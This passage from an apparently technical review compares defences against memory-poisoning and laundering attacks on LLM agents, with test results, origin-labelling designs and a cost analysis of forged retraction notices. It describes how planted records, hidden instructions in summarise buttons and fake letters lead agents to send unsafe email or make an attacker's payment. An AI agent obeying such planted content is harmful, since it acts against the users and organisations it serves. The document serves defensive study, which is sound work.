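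The main tests used three workloads. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Planted record without a recognised signature | Planted record signed by the agent | Agent's summary of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tests use fixed attacks and a scripted program instead of a language model, so they always give the same result. They show that the mechanism works as designed, but they do not measure how often it would stop a real attacker. They also give every link a weight of 1, so they do not cover a weak link like the one in the chain above.

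Some small tests used real models. GPT-5.3-Codex sent an unsafe email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, although with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. On six banking tasks, an agent set up to trust tool results made the attacker's payment every time without a defence and never with one. The agent completed two of the six tasks when the defence only blocked the payment, and four when it replaced the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill, but the benchmark specified which bill to trust.

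### Authority fixed by origin

Louck argues that an attacker can manipulate both a record's wording and its links, so neither should determine what the record may authorise. In Louck's system, TMA-NM, software labels each item with its source channel when the agent stores it. Users and trusted tools can authorise actions, the agent's own notes can only inform answers, and outside content can't authorise anything consequential. Anything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, however many steps removed.

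Under this rule, the standing order at the end of the chain would still be untrusted. The agent could place it only if two independent trusted sources supported it, or if the user gave a single-use approval for that exact action. Ten planted websites would not count as support, but a register that had copied A's certificate might, because the system relies on someone to specify which sources are independent.

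Louck checked the design on a small formal model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 states. Part of the argument for larger stores was worked out by hand. In tests on eight frontier models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against Louck's versions of existing defences. They never succeeded against TMA-NM, which still allowed the legitimate tasks.

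The guarantee depends on the channel labels being right. If the forged certificate arrives through a purchasing tool that the factory trusts, it counts as trusted too. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported also pose a problem, because their hidden instructions arrive as a message from the user. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels individual claims in a similar way and lets a claim gain authority when a user explicitly asks the agent to keep it. Such a button could imitate this request.

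A record with a genuine origin can also be unfit for use. Shen and colleagues point out that an organisation's own revoked policy passes every provenance check. Origin labels limit the harm poisoned records can do, but an operator still needs the links between records and the conclusions drawn from them to tell which conclusions to retract.

### False alarms

Suppose a competitor sends the factory a fake letter from the certifying body, claiming that A's genuine certificate is a forgery. If the agent acts on the letter, it withdraws a true certification and everything based on it. The better the software is at finding dependent records, the more correct information one fake letter can remove.

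A brief search found no experiments that send agents forged retraction notices and measure what the agents discard. NAQD-Env, which requires the model to obey even poorly verified revocations, does not measure this harm either. The defences above mostly guard against too much trust. In TMA-NM, for instance, a trusted tool's result becomes untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, so an attacker could discredit sound results by getting outside text into the inputs.

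How to respond to a notice depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose, as before, that a good order gains the factory one unit and a bad one loses five. Holding the order while someone phones the certifying body costs 0.2, and the call settles the question. Let *p* be the probability that the notice is true, and assume that the order is bad if it is. The expected gains are:

- go ahead: (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*
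- hold and check: (1 − *p*) − 0.2 = 0.8 − *p*
- cancel: 0

Holding the order is best when *p* is between 4% and 80%. Even a doubtful notice therefore justifies a short delay, but cancelling without a check requires strong evidence.

An attacker can exploit this by sending many false notices. Each notice costs the factory 0.2 to check, and if only one in 30 is true, *p* falls to about 3%. Ignoring them all then looks best, so the factory misses the real warning. The factory can avoid this by handling notices from verified senders separately and limiting how often an unknown sender can cause a delay.

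The published designs mostly leave retraction to someone with established authority. In *ClawMMU* (2026), an owner who finds that a source is malicious can revoke it. Each record stores the counter value of every source it came from. Revoking a source raises its counter, which invalidates every record with the old value. MemLineage has the agent's host software sign each deletion. These rules keep outsiders from triggering a retraction directly, but they don't help if a fake letter convinces the owner to make one.

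The costs suggest different rules for different steps:

| Step | Who should be able to trigger it | Harm if the notice is false | Harm from refusing a true notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold actions that rely on the source | Anyone with a specific complaint, within limits | A delay | A bad order |
| Quarantine the source and its dependents | The operator or the source's issuer, once verified | Sound knowledge is unavailable for a time | The agent keeps building on the forgery |
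| Delete them permanently | The operator, after an investigation | Permanent loss of knowledge | Little, if the quarantine works |

The factory should verify the letter using a phone number or address it already had, not one from the letter. It should run the same check before lifting a quarantine, because an attacker whose forgery has been caught could send a fake all-clear.

Doyle's truth maintenance system can make a mistaken retraction reversible. The operator records the reason ({letter}, {letter is fake}, forged), meaning that the letter shows the certificate is forged unless the letter is fake. "Forged" is then in, and if the certificate was the only support for A's certification, the certification goes out. If the certifying body says it never sent the letter, the operator adds "letter is fake" as a premise. "Forged" then goes out, and the certification and the preference come back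 in without having to be rebuilt.
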